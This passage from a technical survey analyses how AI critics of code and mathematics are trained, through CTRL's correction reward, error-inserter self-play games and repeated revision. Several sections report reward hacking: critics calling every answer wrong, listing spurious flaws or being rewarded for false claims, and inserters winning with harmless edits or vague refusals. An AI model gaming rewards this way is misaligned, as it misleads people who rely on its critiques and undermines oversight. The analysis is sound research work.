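
### First stage: critiques written with test results in view

The untrained model's critiques rarely led to a successful revision, so reinforcement learning alone would have had few successes to build on. The team therefore began with supervised fine-tuning. They ran each program on its tests, turned the outcome into a hint and had the model write a critique with the hint in view. There were four kinds of hint:

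- If the program passed every test, the hint said that it was correct and recommended brief, positive feedback.
- If it failed every test, the hint called it entirely wrong and recommended asking for a fresh start.
- If it passed some tests, the hint gave the input, the expected output and the actual output.
- If it crashed, the hint gave the code and the error message.

For the averaging function, the hint might give the input [2, 4, -6], the expected output 3 and the actual output 2. The model would still have to identify the divisor as the error. But if every test list included a zero or a negative number, the function would fail every test, and the hint would describe it as entirely wrong because of a one-word mistake. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that fixed templates may miss such nuances.

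The team discarded critiques that mentioned the hint, removed the hints from the prompts and fine-tuned the critic on the remaining examples. As with SCRIT's contrastive critiques, the model that writes the training examples has information that the critic will not have later.

Fine-tuning improved the critic's verdicts but not the revised programs. The critic's average F1 score for recognizing passing and failing programs rose from 61.2 to 68.6. On CodeContests, a benchmark of difficult competition problems, the reviser solved 8.36% of problems with the fine-tuned critic's critiques, the same as with the untrained critic's.

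### Second stage: comparing critiques within a group

For the second stage, the team used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the value network with a simple comparison. The critic writes a group of G critiques of the same program, and the reviser acts on each one separately. The advantage of critique i, which serves as Ψ in the policy-gradient update, is

$$A_i = \frac{R(y_i) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

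where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the averaging function and only the one about the divisor leads to a passing program. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful critique has an advantage of (1 - 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of (0 - 0.25) / 0.433 = -0.58. The update makes the successful critique more likely and the other three less likely.

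If all four critiques succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from the group. CTRL uses groups of eight. If critiques of a program succeed 5% of the time, about 66% of its groups will contain no successes. If they succeed half the time, fewer than 1% of its groups will contain only successes or only failures. Training therefore concentrates on programs that the reviser can fix with some critiques but not others.

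The full objective for a group is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\left(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(Q_\theta \,\|\, Q_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here ρ is the probability of a critique under the updated critic divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clip limits how far one batch can move the critic. For a good critique, the objective stops rising once ρ exceeds 1 + ε. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, weighted by β, which is 0.001 in CTRL.

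GRPO removes the value network, but it can still reward a critique for a correction it didn't cause. If only one critique in a group of eight is followed by a correct revision, its advantage is 2.65, even if the reviser ignored it and found the bug alone. The advantage also applies to the whole critique. If a critique correctly identifies a wrong divisor but also reports a deletion that didn't happen, a successful revision makes the model more likely to produce both claims.

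### A model of repeated revision

A reviser can act on a critique, receive a critique of the new program and revise again. Xie and colleagues describe this process with two probabilities: the chance k that a right program stays right after a revision, and the chance r that a wrong program becomes right. If a is the share of programs that are right before a round, the share afterwards is

$$a_{\text{next}} = a\,k + (1 - a)\,r$$

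In their example of strong critiquing, 10% of programs are right at the start, k is 0.9 and r is 0.3. After one round, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36% are right. After two rounds, 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.3 = 51.6% are right. The share keeps rising towards a limit of

$$\frac{r}{r + (1 - k)} = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.1} = 75\%$$

At that point, each round breaks as many programs as it repairs. For the weak critic, with k at 0.7 and r at 0.15, the limit is only 33%. A set of programs that starts above the limit gets worse with revision, so a critic that reviews mostly good code needs a very high k.

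The team also simulated using an imperfect judge to choose the final program. A strong critic with a weak judge did better than a strong judge without a critic. They use this result as part of their case for training critics to help with revision, not just to give accurate verdicts.

### Results on CodeContests

The first column of figures in the table is the percentage of problems solved. The second is the percentage of all problems where a wrong program became right, and the third is the percentage where a right program became wrong.

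| What the reviser received | Solved | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first program) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Critique from the untrained model | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critique from the untrained model, written with test results in view | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| Critique after fine-tuning | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critique after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
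| The same critic, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |
| The same critic, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

After reinforcement learning, the critic helped as much without test results as the untrained model did with them. Almost two thirds of its advantage over the fine-tuned critic came from its advice breaking fewer correct programs. Its advice broke 11% of them, compared with 38% for the fine-tuned critic's.

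These percentages are based on few programs. CodeContests has 165 test problems, so about 13 programs per run were right at the start. The fine-tuned critic broke five of them on average, and the final critic one or two. The overall gain from 7.88% to 11.76% is about six problems. Averaging over five runs reduces the noise from sampling, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

Applying the two-probability model to the first round gives a k of 0.89 and an r of 0.05. If these held in later rounds, the reviser would solve 17.8% of problems after three rounds and 22.0% after five, but it solved 15.15% and 16.24%. This is probably because the easiest repairs come first, so the chance of repairing a program falls each round, whereas the model keeps it constant.

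The gains were much smaller on easier benchmarks. One round of critiques raised the share of problems solved from 30.5% to 33.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and from 77.8% to 78.8% on MBPP+, a set of basic ones. Five rounds with the untrained critic lowered the MBPP+ result to 76.0%, as the model predicts for a weak critic and a high starting score.

Reinforcement learning barely improved the verdicts, raising their average F1 from 68.6 to 69.1. The paper lists the separate F1 scores as 93 for passing programs and 45 for failing ones. These can't both be right if fewer than 8% of the programs passed, so the labels are probably swapped. In that case, the final critic was still poor at recognizing correct programs, which matters because its verdict determines when revision stops.

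### A stronger reviser

Xie and colleagues also paired the critic with GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one the critic had trained with. GPT-4o wrote the first programs and revised them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after one round.

| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 32.3 | 77.7 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.2 | 35.4 | 76.7 |
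| GPT-4o | 21.0 | 34.8 | 77.4 |
| CTRL | 23.0 | 33.4 | 77.8 |

On CodeContests, the CTRL critic helped GPT-4o more than GPT-4o's own critiques did, and five rounds raised the result to 25.5%. The team presents this as evidence for scalable oversight, since a weaker model helped a stronger one. But on LiveCodeBench, the CTRL critic did worse than either untrained critic after both one round and five. It had the highest average over the three benchmarks, though only by 0.35 points after one round. The benefit to GPT-4o is therefore clear only on the hardest problems.

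The critic's verdicts also carried over to some extent to JudgeBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers. It picked correctly 64.3% of the time by majority vote, compared with 50% for random guessing. The answers it judged came from GPT-4o and covered general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

### What the reward measures

The correction reward has three advantages over CriticGPT's design. Nobody has to write or rate a critique. The critic trains on natural errors, because the programs it reads are a model's real attempts to solve the problem. And a critique can't earn a high average reward by sounding good to a rater, because the revised program has to work.

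*Critique-RL* also provides some evidence that a separate critic is worthwhile. After one round of critique and revision, a model's answers were more accurate than a majority vote over 12 answers from a model trained directly to solve the problems.

The first limit is that CTRL needs tests. The team took them from TACO, a collection of 26,443 competition problems, and kept 18,820 problems after removing malformed and duplicate ones. The paper says the method works "without human supervision", meaning that no person supervised the critiques, although people still set the problems. Few everyday programs have such thorough tests, and essays and summaries have none. The method of Yu and colleagues needs no tests, but they concede that its estimate of a critique's usefulness is inaccurate.

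Second, the reward measures whether a critique helps, not whether it is true. One of the CTRL critic's published critiques shows the difference. The problem is to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counts each kind and adds the totals, so it counts some substrings twice. The critique correctly identifies the overlap but wrongly claims that the program doesn't consider every substring, and recommends using nested loops to check each one.

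A reviser that follows this advice would write a correct but slow program. If that program passed, the critic would earn full reward, and training would reinforce the false claim along with the true one. The critique would mislead a person relying on it to understand the original program.

Two other results suggest that the critic often prompts a rewrite rather than a repair. Revised programs had an average similarity to the originals of 0.31 with CTRL and 0.48 with the untrained critic, where 1 means identical code. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL's help ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of first attempts. Xie and colleagues attribute the timeouts to more comprehensive solutions, but advice to try every possibility would also produce more timeouts.

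Third, the reward depends on how well the reviser uses a critique, so the critic adapts to one model's abilities. This may be why its help to GPT-4o was uneven. Human readers differ from both models, and Xie and colleagues didn't test whether the critiques help them. Experiments from October 2025 onwards showed how far a critic can exploit these gaps.

### Cost compared with tampering

Xie and colleagues don't report computing time, but their settings allow a rough count. They trained on 18,820 problems, with four programs for each and eight critiques of each program, and went through the data twice:

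$$18{,}820 \times 4 \times 8 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \text{ million critiques}$$

Each critique also needed a revision and a run of the tests. Critiques were limited to 768 tokens. If revisions had the 1,024-token limit that the team used in its evaluations, training generated at most 2.2 billion tokens, which would cost about $2,200 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens. Updating the critic's weights and running the tests would cost extra.

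The earlier rough estimate for OpenAI's CriticGPT was 7,300 hours of work if tampering and rating took an hour per answer. At $20 an hour, that is $146,000, and McAleese and colleagues also had to pay for the computation to train a reward model and a critic. Both totals rest on assumed prices, so they show only that the correction reward is probably much cheaper where tests already exist. A company that had to write tests for its own code would lose much of that saving.

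The contractors' labels also contain more information than CTRL's rewards. The contractors rated about 52,000 critiques on several questions each, including whether the critique invented a problem. Each of CTRL's 1.2 million rewards is a single bit that depends on both the quality of the critique and luck in the revision. No experiment has trained the same critic both ways, so the cost of reaching a given quality with each method is unknown.

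### Refinements of the reward in 2026

Rewarding improvement, by subtracting the first program's score from the revised program's, would make no difference in CTRL. All the critiques in a group concern the same program, so the subtraction lowers every reward in the group by the same amount, which cancels out when GRPO compares each reward with the group mean.

It does matter when a group contains different first answers. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) works out the effect from the variance of a difference:

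$$\text{Var}(R_1 - R_0) = \text{Var}(R_1) + \text{Var}(R_0) - 2\,\text{Cov}(R_1, R_0)$$

Here R₀ is the score of the first answer and R₁ is the score after revision. Critiques help mainly when the first answer is wrong, so the two scores are only weakly related and the last term offsets little of the others. Subtracting each answer's own first score therefore adds nearly all the variance of R₀, whereas subtracting the average first score of N answers adds only about 1/N of that variance.

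A different baseline is the reviser's success rate without a critique. Suppose the reviser succeeds 60% of the time without a critique, 40% with critique A and 20% with critique B. Both critiques lower the success rate, but GRPO compares them only with each other, so A tends to get a positive advantage. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) tries running the agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps) several times without a critique and subtracting the average result from each critique's reward. With this baseline, both critiques in the example would tend to get negative advantages.

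This baseline doesn't depend on the critique, so before clipping it leaves the average update unchanged. Any benefit must come from less noise or from how clipping affects individual updates. The same paper also tries a paired comparison, in which the agent continues the task once with the critique and once without it, to isolate the critique's effect from sampling luck. Both methods require additional runs, and the paper compared them on only 20 tasks. Its main experiments use the simpler reward for the final outcome.

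Where answers receive partial credit, equal improvements may not be equally difficult. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) gives more reward for improving an answer that is already good. If the score rises from s₀ to s₁ on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic earns

$$\int_{s_0}^{s_1} \frac{ds}{1 - s + \eta} = \log\frac{1 - s_0 + \eta}{1 - s_1 + \eta}$$

where η is a small constant that keeps the reward finite. With η at 0.01, raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.06, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.61. A plain difference would give both the same reward, and the critic would have little reason to look for the last subtle flaws. The formula assumes that the scores are reliable near the top, where a small scoring error now changes the reward a great deal. For tests that a program either passes or fails, it has no effect on GRPO's advantages.

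Other designs combine the correction reward with a direct check on the critic's verdict, as *RefCritic* did in 2025. *ProCrit* (2026), which detects sarcasm in posts with images, rewards the critic for scoring right answers high and wrong ones low, and for feedback that leads a fixed reviser to a better answer. Feedback that doesn't improve the answer is treated as neutral. CTRL, by contrast, gives full reward to a critique of an already correct program if the program stays correct. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), on building web pages, at first rewards only correct diagnosis and later also rewards the improvement from the repair.

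None of these changes makes the reviser better at using a critique. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the reviser instead, using multiple-choice science questions. They rewarded it with 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one, and penalized it by 1 for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for staying wrong. The criticism came from templates that challenged the answer, supported it or asked for a check, without adding any knowledge.

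Accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 45.4% to 55.6% for one with 9 billion. Rewarding only the final answer did little to improve how the model responded to criticism, because that reward can increase both useful corrections and needless reversals. The reported system also included a separately trained module that decided the final answer. In the two-probability model, k and r depend on both the critic and the reviser, so training the reviser can raise them even if the critic stays the same.

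*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) uses tests to train a critic without any revision step. The critic learns to predict whether a program will pass, to score passing programs above failing ones, and to name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a wrong output. The coder trains alongside it, and the coder's reward includes the critic's score only to the extent that the critic's ranking of a group of programs agrees with the test results.

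When the system solves new problems, the critic ranks the candidate programs so that only the most promising ones have to run. On repository tasks, this combination needed 10.7 test runs per solved problem, compared with 18.6 for a coder trained by GRPO alone. It also solved 18.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, up from 14.6%. This critic's training doesn't depend on whether a reviser happens to succeed, but the check on its explanations is coarse. For the averaging function, "wrong output" would be the correct diagnosis even if the critic had not noticed the divisor.

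## Self-play between an error inserter and a critic, from April 2025

The bugs that lowered the accuracy of SCRIT's critic were simple and repetitive, and the model that inserted them was not rewarded for writing better ones. Self-play adds that reward by making the inserter and the critic opponents. The inserter is rewarded when the critic misses its error, and the critic is rewarded when it finds the error. Once the critic reliably spots wrong divisors, for example, the inserter no longer earns a reward for them and has to find harder errors. BugLab used this principle in 2021, but its selector could only pick from a fixed list of small edits, whereas a language model can write any error.

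### Why the inserter must also be paid for validity

Suppose the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets -1. Let v be the share of the inserter's edits that introduce a real error, m the chance that the critic misses a real error, and a the chance that it accepts a harmless edit. The inserter then wins with probability

$$v\,m + (1 - v)\,a$$

A decent critic accepts harmless edits more often than it misses errors, so a is larger than m, and the inserter earns the most reward by making no real errors. If the critic catches 80% of real errors and accepts 90% of harmless edits, an inserter that makes only real errors wins 20% of the time, for an average reward of -0.6. An inserter that only renames `positives` to `values` in the averaging function wins 90% of the time, for an average reward of 0.8.

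The critic also learns to report harmless code, as BugLab's detector did, because it loses a round whenever it correctly accepts the renamed version. A validity test, which checks whether the edit broke the answer, changes the rewards as follows.

| Edit | Critic's verdict is "wrong" | Critic's verdict is "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | Inserter -1, critic 1 | Inserter 1, critic -1 |
| Harmless edit, no validity test | Inserter -1, critic 1 | Inserter 1, critic -1 |
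| Harmless edit, validity test | Inserter -1, critic doesn't play | Inserter -1, critic doesn't play |

With the test, the inserter's chance of winning falls to vm, so it needs errors that are real and hard to find. The critic must also see some unaltered answers, because otherwise it could win every round by calling every answer wrong.

### SPC: one wrong step at a time

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a game for single steps of mathematical solutions. They call the inserter a "sneaky generator". Both players started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters.

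To train the inserter, they took pairs of steps from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. The two steps in a pair follow the same partial solution, but only one is correct. GPT-4 wrote out how to turn the correct step into the wrong one, first choosing one of five types of error: logic, calculation, misread conditions, a wrong rule or formula, or a wrong approach. The inserter learned from 13,000 of these examples.

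The critic learned from 21,800 critiques. A reasoning model wrote them, a GPT-4 model shortened them, and the team kept those whose verdicts matched the human marks. Because this preparation relied on human marks, the paper's claim that the game eliminates manual annotation of steps is true only of the rounds of play.

An altered step must pass a validity test before it counts as an error. A solver (another language model) first writes a solution that reaches the right answer, and the inserter rewrites one step of this solution. The solver then continues several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step passes only if at least 75% of continuations from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do.

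This tests whether a step leads to failure, which is not quite the same as whether the step is false. Suppose the problem is to average the positive numbers in [2, 4, -6]. The solver has found that 2 and 4 add up to 6, and its next step is "There are two positive numbers." The inserter changes this to "There are three numbers in the list," which is true but may lead the solver to divide by three every time. The test would then count a true statement as an error, and the critic would lose the round for accepting it.

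A harmless rewording can also count as an error by chance. If the solver makes four attempts from each version, each with a 50% chance of success, the original step passes its part of the test 31% of the time and the altered step 6% of the time. About 2% of such rewordings would then count as errors.

The test can also reject real errors. Suppose the inserter changes the sum to "2 + 4 = 8". If the solver corrects this in even one continuation, the step no longer counts as an error, although it is plainly wrong. If the solver recovers 20% of the time, the test would reject 59% of such errors over four continuations. The strict threshold therefore favours errors that the solver rarely corrects.

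The labels for correct steps can also be wrong, because those steps come from solutions with the right final answer. A false step that doesn't affect the answer is labeled correct in the training data.

The critic reads the problem, the steps so far and the latest step, then writes a short critique that ends in a verdict. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets -1. These rewards depend only on the verdict, so a critic can win with a wrong explanation. The inserter trains on equal numbers of three outcomes: edits that failed the validity test, real errors that the critic caught, and real errors that it missed. Only the missed errors earn the inserter a positive reward.

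An ablation supports rewarding the inserter for valid errors. Before self-play, 21.5% of the inserter's edits passed the validity test. When Chen and colleagues left failed edits out of its training, the share fell to 12.1%, and the errors that passed fooled the critic no more often. With the full reward, the share rose to 33.6% after two rounds.

The first round raised the critic's score on ProcessBench, a benchmark of steps that people have marked as right or wrong, from 70.8% to 76.8%. In the second round, the new inserter beat the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's score to 72.0%. The team suggests that the critic overfitted and had little left to learn from such one-sided games.

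They therefore matched the new inserter against the original critic, and the inserter won 32.5% of the games. They then trained the original critic again on these games and those from the first round. This produced the final score of 77.7%.

The final critic is the original one trained on about twice as much data, half of it from a better inserter. The team didn't train a critic on the same amount of data from the original inserter, so the last 0.9 points may come from the amount of data rather than the better inserter.

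**Results on natural errors.** The benchmarks contain steps that models wrote while trying to solve problems. Half of the steps are wrong, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 70.1 | 68.5 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, prompted | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
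| SPC before self-play | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| SPC after one round | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| SPC after two rounds | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |

Training on inserted errors therefore improved the critic's verdicts on natural ones, unlike in the SCRIT experiment. But the improvement on DeltaBench, which uses long solutions from reasoning models, came entirely from fewer false alarms. The critic accepted 68.2% of correct steps, up from 45.9%, but caught 52.8% of wrong steps, down from 64.0%.

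Chen and colleagues also used the critic to guide solvers. It checked each step as the solver wrote it, and the solver rewrote any rejected step up to five times. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 54.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 78.0% to 83.0% for Qwen2.5-32B. A majority vote over five unguided solutions did about as well, at 55.6% and 82.0%. Combining the critic with the vote did best, at 62.8% and 85.2%.

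On the much harder AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-32B scored 16.7% with voting alone and 23.3% with voting and guidance together, a difference of two problems out of 30.

### Hallucination Self-Play: errors without a solver

A sentence in a summary can't be tested by its effect on a final answer, the way a mathematical step can. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets up a game for answers based on a document. The inserter writes an answer that contradicts the document or adds something the document doesn't support. The critic (the paper calls it a detector) looks for such claims. One version of the critic gives its reasoning first.

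The critic reads each false answer ten times. If c is the share of readings in which it detects a problem, the inserter earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \\ 1 - c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The inserter receives a reward of 0.9 for an error that the critic catches once in ten readings, and nothing for an error that the critic always catches or, unlike in SPC, never catches. This limits the game to errors that the critic can sometimes catch and removes some answers that contain no error, but it also removes the errors that the critic can't detect at all.

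Instead of a solver, the team used two rough checks. The inserter's answer qualifies for a reward if it omits the known correct answer, or if it names a person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the document. The inserter soon learned to pass these checks by refusing to answer or writing something vague, which leaves out the correct answer without stating anything false. The team added a penalty of -1 for such responses.

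Yang and colleagues removed the checks in turn to see what they contributed. They generated 500 answers with each version and read ten by hand.

| Checks in use | Real errors among ten answers | Answers with a positive reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 91 of 500 |
| No penalty for vague answers | 7 | 277 of 500 |
| No validity checks | 0 | 500 of 500 |

Without validity checks, the inserter wrote true answers, as expected from the payoffs. Ten answers are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but a fall from nine to none is unlikely to be due to chance. The reported average reward without checks was 1.0, which is puzzling because the published formula allows at most 0.9 and gives no reward for an answer that the critic never flags. The team may have used a different formula for this test.

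**Results.** On RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked unsupported claims in model-written text, the reasoning critic's F1 was 72.9 after one round, 73.8 after two and 74.3 after three. The same model trained by reinforcement learning on human labels scored 70.1, and a prompted GPT-4o scored 74.5. Most of the gain over human labels came from recall, which was 72.4% after three rounds, compared with 63.1% for the model trained on human labels.

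The comparison with GPT-4o makes the method look stronger than it is. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same 7-billion-parameter model on RAGTruth's human labels, without written reasoning, gave an F1 of 78.9. One round of self-play raised that modestly, to 80.5. Where labelled natural errors existed, training on them helped more than three rounds of self-play.

The most useful ablation separates the effect of self-play from that of additional training. The team trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, for two rounds against an inserter that kept learning and for two rounds against a frozen one, with the same amount of reinforcement learning in each case. The scores are averages over the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact, a collection of tests for unsupported claims.

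| Inserter | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Frozen | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the gains over several rounds to the inserter's progress, but nearly all of the 10.8-point gap in round 2 comes from the collapse of the critic that faced the frozen inserter. Stopping that critic after one round would have left it only 1.1 points behind. The experiment is better evidence that repeated training on stale errors harms the critic than that an improving inserter brings large gains.

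*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reports a similar comparison for agents that repair software. Agents that kept inserting new bugs as they trained did better than agents that practised only on bugs from earlier rounds of self-play. How the bugs were inserted made less difference.

### GASP: the solver as its own opponent

In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) used a method called GASP to train a solver to recover from errors, instead of training a separate critic. They also tested whether the solver could find and explain errors.

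One model plays both roles. It first writes a correct solution to a problem that it solves reliably. As the inserter (a "polluter" in the paper), it then edits a passage that makes up about a tenth of the solution's reasoning. As the solver, it continues from the edited passage to a final answer. The solver gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right, and the inserter gets a reward of 1 if it is wrong.

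GASP prompts the inserter to write a false mathematical statement but doesn't check that the statement is false, either in a separate test or in the reward. Harmless edits still get little reward, because the solver usually reaches the right answer after them. A true but misleading statement, such as the remark about three numbers in the list, gets as much reward as a false one. This matters less than in SPC, because GASP never labels the statement as false and only trains the solver to reach the right answer despite it.

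The solver almost never recovers at first, and a group of attempts that all fail gives GRPO no training signal. GASP uses groups of 64, but at a recovery rate of 1% only 47% of them contain a success, and at 0.1% only 6% do. GASP therefore adds repair guidance. Given the original and edited passages side by side, the model writes a short correction. Training then makes that correction more likely when the model is given only the edited passage.

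The table shows results on MR-GSM8K, where a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution and explain the mistake. The figures are percentages.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 10.7 | 16.2 |
| Self-play without repair guidance | 11.2 | 19.2 | 28.7 |
| GASP with an inserter that never learns | 13.0 | 22.4 | 33.0 |
| GASP with repairs written by GPT-5 | 15.1 | 25.9 | 38.7 |
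| GASP with errors inserted by GPT-5 | 40.8 | 56.0 | 68.5 |
| GASP | 43.7 | 59.3 | 72.7 |

The team gave every method the same budget of generated solutions, so additional data can't explain these differences. Training the inserter added 31 to 40 points. Yet GPT-5, without any training in the game, was nearly as good an opponent. This suggests that the solver needs errors that can mislead it, and that self-play is one way to get them without a more capable model.

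Guidance mattered just as much. Li and colleagues found that the models assigned low probability to GPT-5's repairs, which they argue made the repairs inefficient to learn from.

The trained model recovered from inserted errors far more often than from its own. When GPT-5 inserted errors into solutions to grade-school problems that Qwen3-4B solved reliably, the trained model reached the right answer 98.2% of the time, up from 13.8%. When shown its own wrong solutions, it corrected 9.3% of them, up from 2.3%. The two tests aren't equally hard, because a model's own mistakes occur on problems it finds difficult.

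### Who certifies that an error is an error?

The validity tests in SPC and Hallucination Self-Play, and the reward in GASP, depend on answers that people supplied. If a model writes the answers too, they may contain its own misunderstandings. For example, the inserter, the critic and the model that writes the tests might all interpret "at most 5" as "below 5". If the inserter then changes `< 5` to `<= 5`, it corrects the program, but the tests fail. The edit therefore counts as a real error, and the critic earns a reward for marking correct code as wrong.

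*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) studies this problem in a simpler loop without an inserter or a critic. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, writes a specification, a program that implements it and an example call. It then tries eight times to predict the output from the specification and the call alone. A task enters the training data only if between one and seven attempts match the answer key, a range the paper calls the pass band. The model trains on the matching attempts.

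The team first fine-tuned the model to read "at most n" as "less than n". They then compared two answer keys, one from running the model's own program and the other from running a program the model had written for the same specification before the fine-tuning.

The model's own programs contained the misreading in all 1,302 tasks that the team checked over three rounds. After three rounds of training on the key based on those programs, the model answered at most 3% of test questions correctly. With the independent key, it answered between 23% and 58% correctly across four runs. These results are an upper bound on how much an independent key can help, because the team knew that the key's author didn't share the mistake. In practice, different models may share errors that nobody has identified.

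Running code corrected the model's mistakes about what code does. Python rounds 54.5 to 54, but the original model rounded such numbers away from zero in 61% of its answers. Training on the results of running code cut this to 4%. However, running code can't show what a specification was intended to mean.

Even a correct answer key may have no effect, because the pass band can filter out the task. A task that the model answers correctly on only 1% of its attempts has less than an 8% chance of entering the training data. Chauhan and colleagues planted a second misreading, which made the model count from zero almost every time it was asked for the "k-th smallest" number. In the first round of one run, the independent key was right on 395 of 428 checkable tasks, but only one task on this topic passed the filter. Six rounds reduced the misreading only from 100% to 96%.

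Hallucination Self-Play has a similar filter, since it gives no reward for an error that the critic misses in all ten attempts. SPC's best results came from pairing a successful and a failed critique of the same step, which is impossible when the critic fails on every attempt. Both games can improve a weak ability, but they offer little direct help with errors that the critic never catches.

**Training can overcorrect an error.** In the run with the best results on "at most n", the model answered 88% of test questions correctly after six rounds, but all the test questions used lists that contained n. On lists without n, where the misreading doesn't affect the answer, correct answers fell from 37 of 50 to 23. The model had begun to also count the nearest number above the limit.

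The training tasks could do little to prevent this, because only 4 of 10,924 involved a list without the limit. When the team asked for such lists, the model wrote none in 2,061 checkable tasks. It often changed the specification instead, for example by adding that the limit itself doesn't count. This was partly due to how the team had planted the misreading, since the original model did write some of these lists. Still, the result suggests that a critic trained on errors from only one side of a boundary may also learn the wrong boundary.

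### Do the games converge, cycle or stall?

A game like this could settle at a point where neither side gains by changing. It could also go in circles, with the inserter returning to old errors once the critic no longer catches them. The published runs, two rounds for SPC and at most three for Hallucination Self-Play, are too short to tell which happens. Neither team reports a test for cycling, which would run the final critic on errors from every earlier inserter.

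Other results also suggest stalling. SPC's critic got worse when it played an opponent of its own generation, and the team avoided the problem by going back to an older critic. In Hallucination Self-Play, the gain on RAGTruth shrank from 0.9 points in the second round to 0.5 in the third. Neither method's payoffs reward realism, so an inserter may also come to insert errors that no model would make by itself.

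Useful examples can also become scarce. In the loop that Chauhan and colleagues studied, the training sets for tasks about Python's behaviour shrank four- to eightfold within two rounds. In one run, the number of new tasks that exposed the rounding mistake fell from 60 to 20.

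## How critics earn reward without giving useful critiques, from October 2025

Reinforcement learning strengthens any habit that raises a critic's reward, even if it makes the critiques worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. Papers from October 2025 onwards describe critics that gave nearly every answer the same verdict, listed far too many flaws, or listed the same flaw repeatedly. A critic could also write out the solution instead of a critique, though nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

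### One-sided verdicts

In an invented example, a model has answered 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and a critic calls every answer wrong. The reviser tries to fix them all, repairing 12 of the 30 wrong answers and breaking 10 of the 70 right ones. If the reward counts only repairs, the critic gets credit for 12, but the number of right answers has risen only from 70 to 72.

*Critique-RL* tested three rewards based on the reviser's answers before and after the critique, using grade-school mathematics problems and a model with 3 billion parameters.

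- **Final correctness** pays 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- **Change** pays the revised answer's score minus the first answer's score.
- **Weighted repair** pays 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

None of the three rewards worked well. Under the first two, the reviser broke fewer right answers as training went on but got little better at repairing wrong ones, because the critic mostly encouraged it to change nothing. Under the weighted repair reward, the reviser repaired more wrong answers but kept breaking right ones. In all three runs, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. The paper shows these trends only as training curves, without the values.

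The first two rewards always rank critiques of the same answer in the same order, so it makes sense that they had similar effects.

The third reward fails because it makes breaking an answer too cheap. The table extends the invented example to two more critics.

| Critic | Repaired | Broken | Right afterwards | Weighted repair reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every answer right | 0 | 0 | 70 | 14.0 |
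| Calls every answer wrong | 12 | 10 | 72 | 24.0 |
| Objects selectively | 8 | 1 | 77 | 21.8 |

The selective critic leaves the most right answers but earns less than the one that objects to everything. Suppose an objection repairs 40% of wrong answers and breaks one in seven right ones, as in the second row. If p is the chance that an answer is right, objecting raises the expected number of right answers when

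$$0.4\,(1-p) > \tfrac{1}{7}\,p$$

This holds when p is below 74%. The weighted repair reward subtracts only 0.2 for each broken answer, which raises the threshold to 93%, so the critic gets more reward by objecting even to answers that are very probably right.

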